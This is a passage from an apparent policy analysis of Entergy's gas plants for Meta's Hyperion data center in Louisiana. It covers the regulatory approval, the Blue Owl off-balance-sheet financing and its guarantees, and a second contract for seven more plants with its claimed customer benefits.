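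This is reasonable evidence that Entergy did not overpay for gas plants. But Lewis had asked whether three gas plants owned by Entergy were the cheapest way to supply Meta, and the evidence does not show that. Hand answered that combined-cycle plants can run around the clock, as Meta's computers do. An open competition could have compared the plants with alternatives such as a combination of solar, batteries and power from existing plants.

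### Redacted terms

Opponents had trouble examining the deal. In the public version of *Direct Testimony of Catherine Kunkel*, filed for the two groups, even the data center's expected demand in megawatts is blacked out. Arbaje writes that Entergy also put some material in a more restricted category that ten people, most of whom worked for nonprofits, could not see even after signing nondisclosure agreements.

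Sisung told the commissioners that there had been "no backroom deal", because every party that signed a confidentiality agreement eventually got access. His account and Arbaje's can both be true if a group's lawyers and expert witnesses could read documents that its own staff could not. Entergy and the staff defended the secrecy as normal protection for commercially sensitive information.

Meta was not a party to the case. The two groups asked the commission to bring Meta and Laidley into the case or dismiss the application, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Motion Filed to Bring Transparency to Meta’s Fossil Fuel Powered Data Center*. In April 2025 they asked the commissioners to step in, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. They never got to question Meta under oath, which left Entergy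 to describe Meta's intentions, including whether it was likely to stay after 15 years.

### Sudden swings in demand

Thousands of chips in a training cluster start and pause the same calculation together, so the cluster's demand can change very quickly. HickoryLedge, an engineering consultancy that testified for the two groups, cited a 50 MW data center whose demand jumped from 6 to 30 MW in about a quarter of a second. Meta's data center would be more than 40 times as large.

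HickoryLedge warned that such swings could disrupt service in north Louisiana and damage equipment at nearby power plants. The Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta’s Mega Data Center Could Strain Louisiana’s Grid* (2025) notes that the Grand Gulf nuclear plant in Mississippi is less than 60 miles away. A sudden disconnection could also be dangerous. Virginia narrowly avoided a large blackout in 2024 when 60 data centers went offline at once. Even without a blackout, Entergy might have to keep its gas plants running for stability when cheaper power was available.

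Entergy agreed to several measures in response:

- It will install monitoring equipment at the substation that serves Meta and report any serious problems each year.
- It will not charge other customers for major upgrades needed solely because of Meta's effect on the grid.
- It will normally run the new plants only when they are economic, and will keep records of any exceptions.
- Within 90 days of approval, it will file a study of what would happen if Meta's computers suddenly disconnected.

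The rule on upgrades partly protects customers, but it did not stop Entergy from charging them for the Mount Olive–Sarepta line, which the settlement covers separately. The study was due after approval, so the commissioners had to vote without its results.

### The settlement

Entergy and the commission's staff reached a settlement on 2 July 2025. Walmart, the Sierra Club and the Southern Renewable Energy Association joined an expanded version on 11 July. Entergy's added obligations included promises to try to find 500 MW of solar power and apply for approval within six months, and to propose adding wind to its fast-track process for buying renewable power.

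The settlement approved the plants but deliberately did not approve the contract with Meta. Shelton said this seemed wrong to her at first, but she came to see it as a way for the commission to "keep its powder dry". If Entergy later weakened the contract or failed to enforce it, the commission could still find that the company had acted imprudently and make its shareholders bear the loss.

Burke was skeptical, telling Muller that Entergy could change the contract without the commission's permission and that the commission had not historically forced the company to absorb such losses. Entergy must tell the commission about any material change, but it can do so up to 30 days afterward.

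Another clause could shift costs to customers. Entergy will set aside some of Meta's payments and use them to offset rates over time. If this reserve runs out and Entergy earns less than its allowed return as a result, it can ask the commission to let it recover the entire shortfall. The attachment that explains how the reserve works is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how likely this is.

Opponents included industrial companies as well as environmental and consumer groups. The Louisiana Energy Users Group, whose roughly 28 members include Dow, ExxonMobil and Shell, warned of "unprecedented risk" to existing customers and estimated that the data center would increase Entergy's electricity needs in Louisiana by about 30 percent. These companies buy a lot of power and had no general objection to gas, so their opposition suggests that the financial risk was a serious concern, separate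 from environmental objections.

Critics also noted that Entergy's contract was with Laidley rather than with Meta. Hand pointed to a guarantee from Meta, Laidley's parent company. At the staff's request, Entergy had obtained a New York law firm's opinion on the guarantee. Hand argued that because Meta was worth almost $2 trillion, its guarantee was better than a bank's.

### The vote of 20 August 2025

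The commission had planned to vote in October, after its administrative law judge made a recommendation. At Entergy's request, it moved the vote to 20 August and did not wait for the judge. Hand said waiting would have wasted time because Entergy would have asked the commissioners to approve the settlement whatever the judge recommended. But a recommendation would have given the commissioners an independent assessment of the evidence from a three-day hearing. Sisung and Shelton, who had negotiated the settlement, told them a delay would have no benefit.

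Residents and advocates spoke against the plan for hours. The commission then approved it 4 to 1, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from August 20, 2025 Open Session* (2025). Foster Campbell, a Democrat whose district includes Richland Parish, made the motion, and Mike Francis, Eric Skrmetta and Jean-Paul Coussan supported it. Campbell spoke about poverty in northeast Louisiana and the young people who had to leave to find work. He said that "there's nothing that is bulletproof" but that he was willing to take the chance.

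Lewis, also a Democrat, cast the dissenting vote. He had supported the data center but said there were "a lot of things I just can't verify at the moment". He had asked Hand how Entergy would deal with a larger campus, since Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had mentioned 5 GW. Hand answered that Entergy was planning for 2.2 GW of computers. Entergy has since planned seven more plants for the campus, and opponents have asked the commission to reopen its August decision because of how Meta financed the project.

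### Rising costs

Louisiana Economic Development announced the groundbreaking for the two Richland Parish plants on 1 December 2025. By then, Entergy had fixed the price of the turbines and other major equipment, but not all other costs. Hand had said in August that labor, concrete and steel still had to be negotiated. Rosenbloom explained that fixing the entire construction price would have cost much more.

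In May 2026, about when Entergy's first quarterly construction report was due, the projected cost reportedly rose 13 percent, from $3.9 billion to $4.4 billion. The $3.9 billion may include other work, such as the transmission line, because Hand gave a figure of $3.2 billion for the three plants. These figures alone therefore don't show that the plants' cost rose by $1.2 billion.

In November, Hawkins (2026) reported in *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar* that one of the plants was over its original budget. A few days later, Henegan and Schreiber (2026) wrote more generally in *Why Entergy is building new gas plants to power Meta center* that the plants were exceeding their projected costs.

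Meta's minimum charge should rise to cover the overruns while the contract lasts. But if Meta left after 15 years, about half of any overrun would be unpaid. The commission will review the spending once the plants are finished and can refuse to let Entergy recover any spending it finds imprudent. Costs that rose despite good management would stay in rates. If Meta left before the contract ended, its termination fee would still reflect the original estimate. One of the two events that Shelton had hoped were remote has already happened.

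## October 2025 to February 2026: the $27 billion financing

Two months after the commission approved the gas plants, Meta gave up most of its ownership of the data center they would supply. On 21 October 2025 it announced a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm. The venture owns the campus, and Blue Owl's side borrowed $27.3 billion, which does not count as debt in Meta's accounts. Meta will rent the campus and can leave about four years after the first buildings open. Opponents of the gas plants argued that other electricity customers were now more likely to pay for the plants.

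### Who owns the campus and who pays

Meta (2025) announced that Blue Owl's funds would own 80 percent of the venture and Meta 20 percent. Each side promised to pay its share of the roughly $27 billion in development costs, which cover the buildings and their long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The list does not include the computers, which Meta presumably buys itself.

The arrangement involves four main companies, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Louisiana Data Centers* (2026), which the research group Empower prepared.

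- Beignet Investor LLC, or Beignet for short, belongs to Blue Owl's funds. It sold the bonds and holds 80 percent of the joint venture.
- Project Beignet Holdings LLC is the joint venture itself. Meta holds the other 20 percent.
- Laidley LLC, formerly a Meta subsidiary, now belongs to the joint venture. It owns the campus and has the power contract with Entergy.
- Pelican Leap LLC, which is still a Meta subsidiary, rents the campus from Laidley.

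Rent will go from Pelican Leap to Laidley, then through the joint venture to Beignet, which will use it to pay the bondholders.

Blue Owl's funds first paid about $7 billion in cash into the venture. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, then received about $3 billion back. Meta's announcement does not give the value of its contribution, but the ownership split allows an estimate. If $7 billion was 80 percent, Meta's 20 percent was worth $1.75 billion after the $3 billion payment, so the land and construction were worth about $4.75 billion before it. In its later accounts, Meta valued its stake at $1.83 billion at the end of 2025, which fits this estimate. MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), an unsigned compilation of documents and press reports, assumes a contribution of only $2 billion to $3 billion and concludes that Meta recovered everything it had spent, which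 Meta's accounts make unlikely.

Published totals for the deal differ. Global Finance's *The New Power Of Private Credit* gives $23 billion for Blue Owl's side and $5.76 billion for Meta's, an 80/20 split of $28.8 billion. According to a Bloomberg report reposted by invest24, the bankers arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity (the investors' own money). Blue Owl's side therefore raised almost $30 billion to cover a $23 billion share.

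The difference is probably for interest. Beignet owes its bondholders about $1.8 billion a year and needs about $6 billion to pay them until Meta's rent starts in 2029. If Bloomberg's figures are right, more than 90 percent of the money on Blue Owl's side is borrowed.

### The bonds

Beignet sold the bonds on 16 October 2025, five days before Meta announced the venture. According to MTS, they pay 6.581 percent interest, 2.25 percentage points more than the US government paid at the time, and the final repayment is due on 30 May 2049. Beignet will repay the debt gradually, whereas most large companies repay a bond all at once at the end. One buyer liked this because investors would get some of their money back even if AI or data centers later ran into trouble.

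The bond manager PIMCO bought about $18 billion of the issue and BlackRock more than $3 billion. The sale was the largest corporate bond sale on record at the time. The Alliance for Affordable Energy counts 384 funds that have held the bonds, including common investment funds. Many people with retirement savings may therefore own a little of Hyperion's debt without knowing it. Because the offering was private, Beignet does not have to publish regular financial reports as a public company must.

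S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* (2025) describes the campus as a 2.064 GW project. Beignet is a new company with one source of income, but the A+ rating is only one step below Meta's because Meta backs much of that income. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that a special guarantee from Meta had set off a bidding war among lenders. No other agency rated the bonds, which is unusual for such a large issue.

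Meta pays for this arrangement through its rent. The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, compared Beignet's 6.58 percent with the 5.44 percent on Meta's own bonds due in 2053, and estimated that Meta would pay about $6.5 billion more than if it had borrowed directly. The estimate assumes Beignet repays no principal until 2049. With gradual repayment, the extra cost is nearer $5 billion, which is still a lot to pay for flexibility and a smaller reported debt.

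The Alliance for Affordable Energy also worries about Blue Owl, which sold $1.4 billion of assets in early 2026 to repay investors who wanted to withdraw from some of its funds. This may matter more for Blue Owl's future projects than for this one, because Beignet is a separate company and had already raised its $27.3 billion.

### The lease and Meta's guarantee

Meta disclosed in its first-quarter 2026 report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that its leases will begin in 2029. Each building has its own lease, with a first term of four years and options to renew for up to 20 years in total. Rent for the first terms totals $12.31 billion, or about $3.1 billion a year.

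A four-year lease would normally make it hard to borrow for 24 years against a campus built for one tenant. Meta solved this with a residual value guarantee, a promise about what the buildings will be worth if it leaves. The guarantee covers the first 16 years of operations.

1. Meta ends a lease or decides not to renew it.
2. The building's market value at that time is compared with a threshold. For the whole campus the threshold starts at about $28 billion and falls over time.
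3. If the building is worth less than its threshold, and certain other conditions are met, Meta pays the venture up to the full difference.

Meta puts its maximum possible loss on the venture at $45.99 billion. Its filing lists the components of that total but gives no amount for the construction money Meta still has to contribute, so the figure for it below is the total minus the other components.

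| Part of Meta's maximum exposure | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Its stake in the venture, as of March 2026 | 2.37 |
| Rent for the first terms | 12.31 |
| Guarantee, at its highest | about 28 |
| Construction money still to contribute | about 3.3 |
| Total | 45.99 |

Meta has accepted other risks too. findvalue23 reports that Meta will cover construction costs beyond 105 percent of the budget and must pay full rent if construction is late, though it gets credits for this later. MTS cites JPMorgan analyst Michael Cembalest's claim that Meta also guaranteed Blue Owl a minimum return. Neither Meta's announcement nor its description of the venture in the quarterly filing mentions this guarantee.

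### If Meta left in 2033

Suppose that all the leases begin in January 2029 and Meta leaves when the first terms end, four years later. The rent and the starting threshold below are Meta's figures. The rest of the example depends on three assumptions:

- Beignet pays only interest until 2029, then makes equal annual payments for 20 years. It would still owe $24.2 billion when Meta left.
- The guarantee threshold has fallen from $28 billion to $25 billion. Cembalest's analysis, as MTS describes it, is that the threshold always stays above the remaining debt.
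- The conditions for the guarantee are met, and the bondholders get their money before the venture's owners do.

Meta pays $12.3 billion in rent over the four years. Beignet's 80 percent share is about $2.5 billion a year, roughly equal to its payments on the bonds. The outcome after that depends on how much the empty campus is worth.

| Value of the campus | Meta's guarantee payment | Meta's rent and guarantee together | Left for the owners after repaying the bonds |
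|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| 25 | 0 | 12.3 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 10 | 22.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 20 | 32.3 | 0.8 |

Meta could leave without paying anything under the guarantee if another AI company wanted the campus. If nobody did, leaving could cost Meta $20 billion on top of the rent, plus most of the roughly $5.7 billion it will have invested in the venture. The Alliance for Affordable Energy is therefore wrong to suggest that Meta could leave in 2033 without substantial financial penalties. The Alliance acknowledges in the same report that Meta had to promise to pay the bondholders even if it pulled out.

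In the worst case here, Meta might prefer to keep renting a campus it did not need. Leaving would cost $20 billion, while another four years of rent at the same rate would cost $12.3 billion, and the threshold would be lower by the end of that period. In the three lower rows, Blue Owl's investors would lose most of their money, but they have put in far less than the bondholders.

A tornado or flood could also destroy the buildings' value. Meta's announcement names Marsh, an insurance broker, as its adviser on risk and insurance but gives no coverage limits. If insurance did not cover all the damage, Meta's guarantee might cover the rest for bondholders, but that depends on the guarantee's other conditions, which Meta's filing does not spell out.

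### Why the debt is not on Meta's balance sheet

A company that controls another business normally has to include that business's debts in its own accounts. For a venture like this one, which accountants call a variable interest entity, control depends mainly on who directs the activities that most affect its economic performance, not only on the size of each owner's stake.

Meta manages the construction and the property, but it decided that the venture's most important activity was remarketing the campus, which means finding new tenants or selling buildings. Because Meta does not control those decisions, it concluded that it did not have to include the venture's assets and debts on its own balance sheet.

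There is some logic to this, because the venture's income should not vary much while Meta is the tenant. Meta's rent is largely settled in advance, and Meta covers large construction overruns. The main uncertainty is the campus's value after Meta leaves. But Meta decides when to leave, and its guarantee covers most of the loss if the campus turns out to be worth little. So it is hard to argue that the landlord's choice of a new tenant matters more than Meta's choice to leave.

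Meta's auditor, EY, accepted the accounting but listed it as a critical audit matter, a label for the judgments that were hardest to audit. EY called the work "especially challenging", according to Villpress' *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*, said the label is rarely applied to a single high-profile transaction at a major client. The finance newsletter deepquarry objected in *Beyond the hype* that auditors use the label to point out complex judgments and that the auditing standard does not link it to questionable accounting. This is a fair reply to the "red flag" headlines, but it does not settle whether Meta's judgment was right.

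*Hyperion irony* (2026), a column in the capital markets publication IFR, argued that keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet "sits uneasily" with the risk investors thought they were taking. Investors bought the bonds largely because they expected Meta to pay.

Once the leases begin, Meta will have to record the rent it owes, but only for the first four years unless it is reasonably certain to renew. It has recorded nothing for the guarantee because it considers a payment unlikely. Meta can consistently treat renewal as uncertain and a payment as unlikely if it thinks it will probably stay, or that the campus would keep its value if it left. But if Meta left and the campus lost value, it would owe much more than its accounts show.

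The rating agencies disagree about how to treat such leases. S&P will count eight years of rent as Meta's debt but not the guarantee, according to MTS. Moody's is more worried. It found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and that more than two-thirds of this was not yet on their balance sheets, IFR reports. In January 2026 Elizabeth Warren and other Democratic senators asked federal financial regulators to investigate the risks of AI debt, citing Meta's deal with Blue Owl.

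### The motion of January 2026

On 14 January 2026, Earthjustice, acting for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists, asked the Public Service Commission to investigate the financing. The commission had approved the gas plants on the understanding that Meta would pay for them for 15 years. The groups argued for a new review because Meta could leave the campus after four years.

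According to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Meta’s New Data Center Financial Arrangement Puts Louisianans at Higher Risk* (2026), the motion asked whether the commission had been misled and whether Entergy had known about the financing before the August vote. If Entergy had known and not disclosed it, the commission could count that against the company when deciding which costs customers should pay. Even if Entergy had not known, the groups wanted the commission to consider whether building the plants was still prudent.

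Earthjustice found that Beignet was registered in Delaware on 20 August 2025, the day of the commission's vote. *Louisiana Regulators Asked to Investigate Shady Meta Financing Deal* treats this as a sign that Meta had been planning the change for months and was waiting for approval. Bloomberg's report on the lenders partly supports this. Bidding was already well advanced when the report appeared on 5 September, so Meta must have been working on some version of the deal before the vote. However, Earthjustice later went too far in saying that Meta "fundamentally changed the financial terms" that day. Registering a company takes little time and commits nobody to anything, and Meta did not enter the venture until October.

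None of this shows what Entergy knew. In The Center Square's *Meta data center’s ownership, financing questioned in Louisiana*, Entergy called suggestions that it had misled regulators "utterly without merit". It added that Meta's financing was outside its own and the commission's purview, and that Meta's guarantee would remain in effect whatever happened to the project's ownership.

The commission discussed the motion on 25 February 2026 and "declined to take action", according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Minutes from February 25, 2026 Open Session* (2026). The minutes record no vote. Hand and Rosenbloom for Entergy, and Shelton and Sisung for the commission's staff, were there to answer questions, as they had been in August when they defended the settlement. At the same meeting, the commission approved up to $550,000 more for outside consultants and lawyers working on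 the gas plant case, whose scope had expanded.

Susan Stevens Miller, the Earthjustice lawyer who argued for the motion, said in the group's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* that the commission was giving other technology companies a "green light" to do the same. Arbaje complained that Meta had once again left Entergy to speak for it.

### What Meta would still owe Entergy

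The lease and the power contract are separate agreements. If Pelican Leap stopped renting the campus in 2033, Laidley would still owe Entergy the minimum charge until the power contract expired in 2041. Without its only tenant, Laidley might not be able to pay. Entergy would then seek payment from Meta Platforms, the parent company, which guaranteed Laidley's obligations when it owned Laidley outright.

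Earthjustice suggested that this guarantee "may not exist" under the new structure. Entergy replied that Meta remains obligated to satisfy Laidley's obligations "regardless of how it may change its ownership structure". A company can guarantee the debts of a business it does not own. Entergy executives also called the 15-year agreement irrevocable, according to Business Report's *Regulators say Meta data center ownership shift doesn’t warrant investigation*. The contract allows early termination for a fee, so they presumably meant that Laidley could not simply stop paying.

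A rough estimate of the amount at stake again assumes that the three plants cost $3.2 billion and that customers pay them off over 30 years at a 7 percent return, starting in 2029. The charges from 2033 through 2040 would then total about $2.2 billion, made up of $0.9 billion in capital cost and $1.3 billion in returns. Meta could easily afford this, since its revenue was $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

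At the end of 2040, about $1.9 billion of the plants' capital cost would still be unpaid, the same amount as if Meta had stayed in the buildings the whole time. Earthjustice's warning that households would pay for the plants if Meta left after four years is therefore misleading. If the guarantee works as Entergy describes, the short lease would not make other customers take over the cost of the plants any sooner.

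Customers could still be worse off if Meta left, because they share the cost of the $550 million Mount Olive–Sarepta line and of reserved pipeline space, and an empty campus would contribute little to either. This could begin in 2033, eight years earlier than if Meta stayed until 2041.

The financing also weakens Hand's argument that Meta was unlikely to spend more than $10 billion in Richland Parish and then leave when its power contract ended. Meta now owns only a fifth of the buildings, so it has less to lose by leaving than Hand implied. The residual value guarantee partly offsets this because it lasts until about 2045, four years after the power contract ends. If Meta left in 2041 and no one else wanted the campus, Meta might still have to pay the venture billions of dollars, but none of that money would go to Entergy's customers.

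The commission therefore had reasonable grounds to think its main protection was intact, but it could have checked this more openly. The guarantee is confidential, so the public has only Entergy's description of it. A short investigation could have established whether any change of ownership affects the guarantee. It could also have established when Entergy learned of Meta's plans, which is still unknown.

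### Paying for the rest of the campus

The Blue Owl deal covers the first phase, about 2 GW. In July 2026, Meta raised the project's cost to more than $50 billion, at least $23 billion above the venture's $27 billion. The difference could be much larger, because the first phase costs about $13 billion per gigawatt without computers, and another 3 GW at that price would cost about $39 billion.

The source of this money is less clear. Meta could pay for some of it directly, since it held about $77 billion in cash equivalents and marketable securities at the end of March 2026. It has also shown that it can repeat the Blue Owl arrangement. On 28 July, two weeks after announcing the Louisiana expansion, Meta (2026) announced a very similar venture with BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas.

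| | Hyperion, first phase | El Paso |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's share | Blue Owl funds, 80% | BlackRock funds, 80% |
| Computing capacity | 2.064 GW | 1 GW |
| Development cost | $27 billion | $14 billion |
| Partner's borrowing | $27.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Partner's first cash payment | $7 billion | $4.9 billion |
| Payment back to Meta | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| First lease term | 4 years | 4 years |
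| Longest possible lease | 20 years | 20 years |
| Guarantee threshold at the start | $28 billion | $13 billion |

The El Paso announcement is evidence that investors will still accept these terms, but it does not mention Hyperion. It also shows that Meta's headline figures can be only a rough guide to the cost of a campus. Meta described El Paso as an investment of "over $10 billion", although the buildings and their equipment alone will cost about $14 billion.

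## March to August 2026: a contract for seven more gas plants

On 27 March 2026, more than three months before Meta announced its 5 GW campus, Entergy said it had signed a second power contract with the company and wanted to build seven more gas plants. The customer is Evest LLC, another Meta subsidiary. Entergy also promised that Meta would pay its full cost of service and that other customers would save about $2 billion over 20 years.

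Entergy's shareholders would also gain. The parent company raised its four-year spending plan from $43 billion to $57 billion, mainly because of the plants for Meta, according to *Meta’s Need for Gas Power Boosts Entergy Spending by $14 Billion* (Saul, 2026). Arbaje estimates that shareholders would make about $8 billion in profit from the new projects over 20 years.

### What Entergy plans to build

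The new plants are combined-cycle plants of 754 MW each, like the first three. Four would be in Richland Parish and three in Pointe Coupee Parish, northwest of Baton Rouge. The table uses figures from Burgess (2026), an energy consultant who testified for the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists.

| Project | Size | Planned opening | Capital cost (millions of dollars) |
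|---|---|---|---|
| Richland gas units 1 and 2 | 1,508 MW | April 2030 | 3,487 |
| Richland gas units 3 and 4 | 1,508 MW | November 2030 | 3,622 |
| Pointe Coupee gas units 1 to 3 | 2,262 MW | January to July 2031 | 5,802 |
| Two batteries built by Entergy | 400 MW | late 2028 | 734 |
| Third battery (DESRI) | 360 MW | not set | confidential |
| Power line to St. Landry, with switching station | about 150 miles | December 2031 | 1,462 |
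| Power line from Smalling to El Dorado | about 90 miles | December 2030 | confidential |
| Local lines and nine switching stations | 20 to 30 miles | August 2030 | confidential |

The gas plants alone come to $12.9 billion, according to *Data centers’ AI boom spurs new natural gas power plans* (Singerman, 2026). Adding the two batteries and the St. Landry project gives $15.1 billion. Burgess usually gives a rounded total of $16 billion, which may include the third battery.

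A figure of $21.37 billion for the whole plan has also circulated. If it is right, the other $6.3 billion must be for things without a public price, such as the lines Meta will fund directly and perhaps some of the renewable and nuclear projects. On the day of the announcement, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) estimated that all ten plants would cost nearly $11 billion. That was much too low, since the seven new ones alone cost more.

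The new plants average $1.84 billion each, compared with $1.07 billion each in Entergy's 2025 estimate for the first three. Unless the two estimates cover different work, the price of a plant of the same size has risen by about 70 percent. Gas turbines are in short supply because so many utilities want them to power data centers.

The plan also includes up to 2,500 MW of renewable power that Meta would help fund, and nuclear uprates, which are modifications that increase an existing reactor's output. It is not clear which reactors would be uprated. T&D World mentions an upgrade at Entergy's River Bend plant. IEEFA's *Entergy’s Meta-pocalypse* (2026) lists, among Entergy's other requests, a $68.7 million uprate at Waterford 3, which is next to one of the first three gas plants. ExchangeMonitor's *Entergy Louisiana, Meta look to add more nuclear* (2026) reported that Entergy and Meta also signed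 a memorandum to explore future nuclear power. The memorandum does not commit either company to a new reactor.

### Why 5 GW of computers would need 7.5 GW of plants

The ten plants would have a capacity of 7,540 MW, about 50 percent more than the campus's 5,000 MW of computers and equal to 69 percent of Entergy Louisiana's current generation, which IEEFA puts at 10,927 MW. The campus's expected demand is confidential. News From The States' *As Meta data center expands, advocates push harder for transparency* (2026) says the campus needs 7.5 GW to operate, but that figure is the capacity of the plants.

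Burgess writes that 385 MW would be about 9 percent of the second phase's maximum load, which implies a maximum of around 4,300 MW. The phase will have about 2,900 MW of computers, which would need about 4,100 MW in total at Epoch AI's ratio for cooling and other losses, so the two estimates roughly agree.

The seven new plants would have about 23 percent more capacity than this. In *Supporting strong protections for customers*, Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, May, says the plants and other resources are designed to meet Meta's projected load and keep an adequate reserve. A utility needs a reserve because plants break down and have to close for maintenance. Entergy belongs to MISO, a regional grid operator that sets reserve requirements for its members. The engineer Miller (2026), who also testified for the two groups, says Entergy found that it would be short of capacity in spring and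 fall, when it normally closes plants for maintenance.

Entergy projects a shortage while Meta's demand is growing and a surplus after 2031. It counts the surplus as a benefit because it could sell the power or avoid building other plants, and it values each spare megawatt at the cost of supplying it from a new gas turbine. Burgess objects that spare capacity could be worth much less if demand from data centers elsewhere in the region falls short of forecasts.

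### What Meta would pay

The contract runs for 20 years from 2028. Meta must give three years' notice if it does not intend to renew.

| Cost | How Entergy recovers it |
|---|---|
| Smalling–El Dorado line, local lines and switching stations | Meta's upfront payment |
| Financing costs while the gas plants are under construction | Meta's upfront payment |
| Gas plants, batteries and St. Landry line during the contract | Rates, offset by Meta's minimum charge |
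| Fixed operating costs, taxes and insurance for the gas plants | Rates, offset by Meta's minimum charge |
| Gas, pipeline reservations and major turbine maintenance | Fuel adjustment clause |
| Electricity to charge the batteries | Fuel adjustment clause |
| Capital cost still unpaid in 2048 | Meta if it renews, otherwise other customers |

This contract is better for other customers than the first in several ways. It lasts five years longer, and Meta's minimum charge would help pay for a major new transmission line, whereas all customers share the cost of the Mount Olive–Sarepta line. Entergy would also depreciate the four Richland plants over 20 years, so that Meta pays off most of their cost.

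The fuel clause is still a weakness. It would include major maintenance averaging about $10.3 million a year per plant, or $72 million a year for all seven and $1.4 billion over the contract. Meta would pay only its share of this, although Entergy would not be building the plants without Meta.

Meta's share of the pipeline reservations would equal its share of the utility's peak demand. Meta would in turn help pay for gas at Entergy's existing plants. Burgess thinks this favors Meta because new pipeline space will probably cost more than Entergy now pays on average, particularly in Pointe Coupee Parish, where the plants will likely need a new pipeline.

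Entergy's published benefit already accounts for its estimates of these pipeline costs and of what Meta would pay toward them. Other customers would be worse off if the pipelines cost more or Meta uses less power than Entergy expects.

### The $2 billion benefit

Entergy compared the next 20 years with and without Evest as a customer. It converted the differences into 2026 dollars, so that money in later years counts for less. Serving Evest would bring Entergy's other customers about $30.4 billion in benefits, mostly payments from Meta, and $28.5 billion in costs. The net benefit, calculated before rounding, is $1.968 billion.

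This is the source of the advertised $2 billion, but that figure depends on Meta renewing the contract and paying off the remaining cost of the plants. If Meta leaves after 20 years, the benefit falls to $991 million. Meta has not agreed to renew, so the lower figure better describes the contract it signed.

In a June response to a newspaper, Entergy (2026) said its agreement with Meta would deliver "at least $2.65 billion" in total benefits, including the $650 million it expects from the first contract. "At least" is hard to justify, because the total would be about $1.64 billion without renewal.

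Divided equally among Entergy Louisiana's roughly 1.1 million customers, $1.968 billion would come to about $7.50 each a month for 20 years, and $991 million to about $3.75. A typical household would get less because factories and other large users would receive bigger shares. Entergy has not calculated the effect on an average household. It says any excess revenue would go to all eligible customer classes in proportion to what they pay in base rates. Burgess fears most of the benefit would stay with large industrial users, which include the first phase of Meta's campus.

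The benefit is small compared with the totals, so modest errors could eliminate it. The table changes one side of the calculation at a time and uses the same rounded totals for both cases.

| Change | Net benefit if Meta renews (billions of dollars) | Net benefit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Entergy's projection | 1.97 | 0.99 |
| Benefits 2% lower | 1.36 | 0.38 |
| Benefits 5% lower | 0.45 | −0.53 |
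| Costs 5% higher | 0.54 | −0.43 |
| Benefits 5% lower and costs 5% higher | −0.98 | −1.95 |

Entergy has already had to correct the calculation once. On 10 June 2026 it reported three errors, including a spreadsheet formula that took numbers from the wrong row. Burgess says correcting this formula alone changed the net benefit by about 100 percent.

### Higher costs and lower demand

Arbaje compares the 3.5 percent margin in the no-renewal case with the overrun of nearly 12 percent on Entergy's first project for Meta. The comparison overstates the danger, because Meta's minimum charge would rise to cover construction overruns that the commission considers prudent. However, Entergy does not expect to make the final adjustment to that charge until about 2035, so other customers might have to cover an overrun for a time. An overrun would also leave more to pay off after 2048.

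Overruns are quite likely at this stage of planning. Engineers grade cost estimates from Class 5, the roughest, to Class 1. Entergy has Class 4 estimates for five of the seven plants and a Class 5 estimate for the St. Landry line. It has allowed about 5 percent for unexpected costs, but Burgess says even a Class 3 estimate can be off by 30 percent. Entergy has ordered turbines from Mitsubishi and plans to use a fixed-price construction contract, which should help limit overruns. But it wants to finish six plants within ten months, and Burgess warns that it may have trouble finding enough workers.

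Lower demand could have a larger effect on Entergy's projection, which assumes that Meta will use enough electricity to pay more than the minimum charge. Burgess found that the benefit would drop significantly if Meta paid only the minimum.

Meta could use less electricity than expected by installing fewer computers, which would reduce its peak demand, or by running them less of the time, which would reduce its load factor (average use as a share of the peak). If peak demand and load factor both fell by 10 percent, Meta would use 19 percent less electricity. Burgess calculated how this would change the benefit, but the result is blacked out in the public version of the testimony.

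Entergy did not test any such case. In a written answer attached to the testimony, it said that it based its assumption on the best information Meta had provided and "remains confident" in that assumption. The load factor it used is confidential, but Burgess calls it very high for any customer. Epoch AI estimates that data centers average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, which gives some reason to doubt Entergy's assumption.

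Burgess also cites a July Bloomberg report that Meta was planning to sell excess computing power, and takes it as a sign that Meta may need less of its own. This is weaker evidence, because the computers will keep running and using electricity if Meta finds buyers.

### What would be left to pay in 2048

Entergy expects the gas plants and batteries to be about 75 percent depreciated when the contract ends. Arbaje applies the remaining 25 percent to their public cost of $13.6 billion and calculates that $3.4 billion would be left to depreciate. A calculation based on the depreciation schedule for the gas plants alone gives nearly the same result.

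| Plants | Capital cost (billions of dollars) | Depreciation period | Years paid by 2048 | Still unpaid (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richland 1 to 4 | 7.1 | 20 years | about 18 | 0.7 |
| Pointe Coupee 1 to 3 | 5.8 | 32 years | about 17 | 2.7 |
| Total | 12.9 | | | 3.4 |

Richland is not fully paid off because the contract starts in 2028, about two years before the plants open. But Pointe Coupee accounts for nearly four-fifths of the unpaid amount. At a 7 percent return, other customers would also pay about $1.4 billion in returns before the plants were paid off.

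In *Enforceable guarantees or pinky promises?*, a paper for the Alliance for Affordable Energy, DiLaura and Meyerkopf (2026) write that gas plants last 30 to 40 years, so the new ones could have more than a decade of use left in 2048.

Burgess recommends that the commission let Entergy recover at most $2 billion from other customers, and only if the plants are still useful. Burgess describes this as an equal split between the company and its customers, which implies a total of about $4 billion. The extra $0.6 billion may be for the St. Landry line.

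### If Meta leaves early

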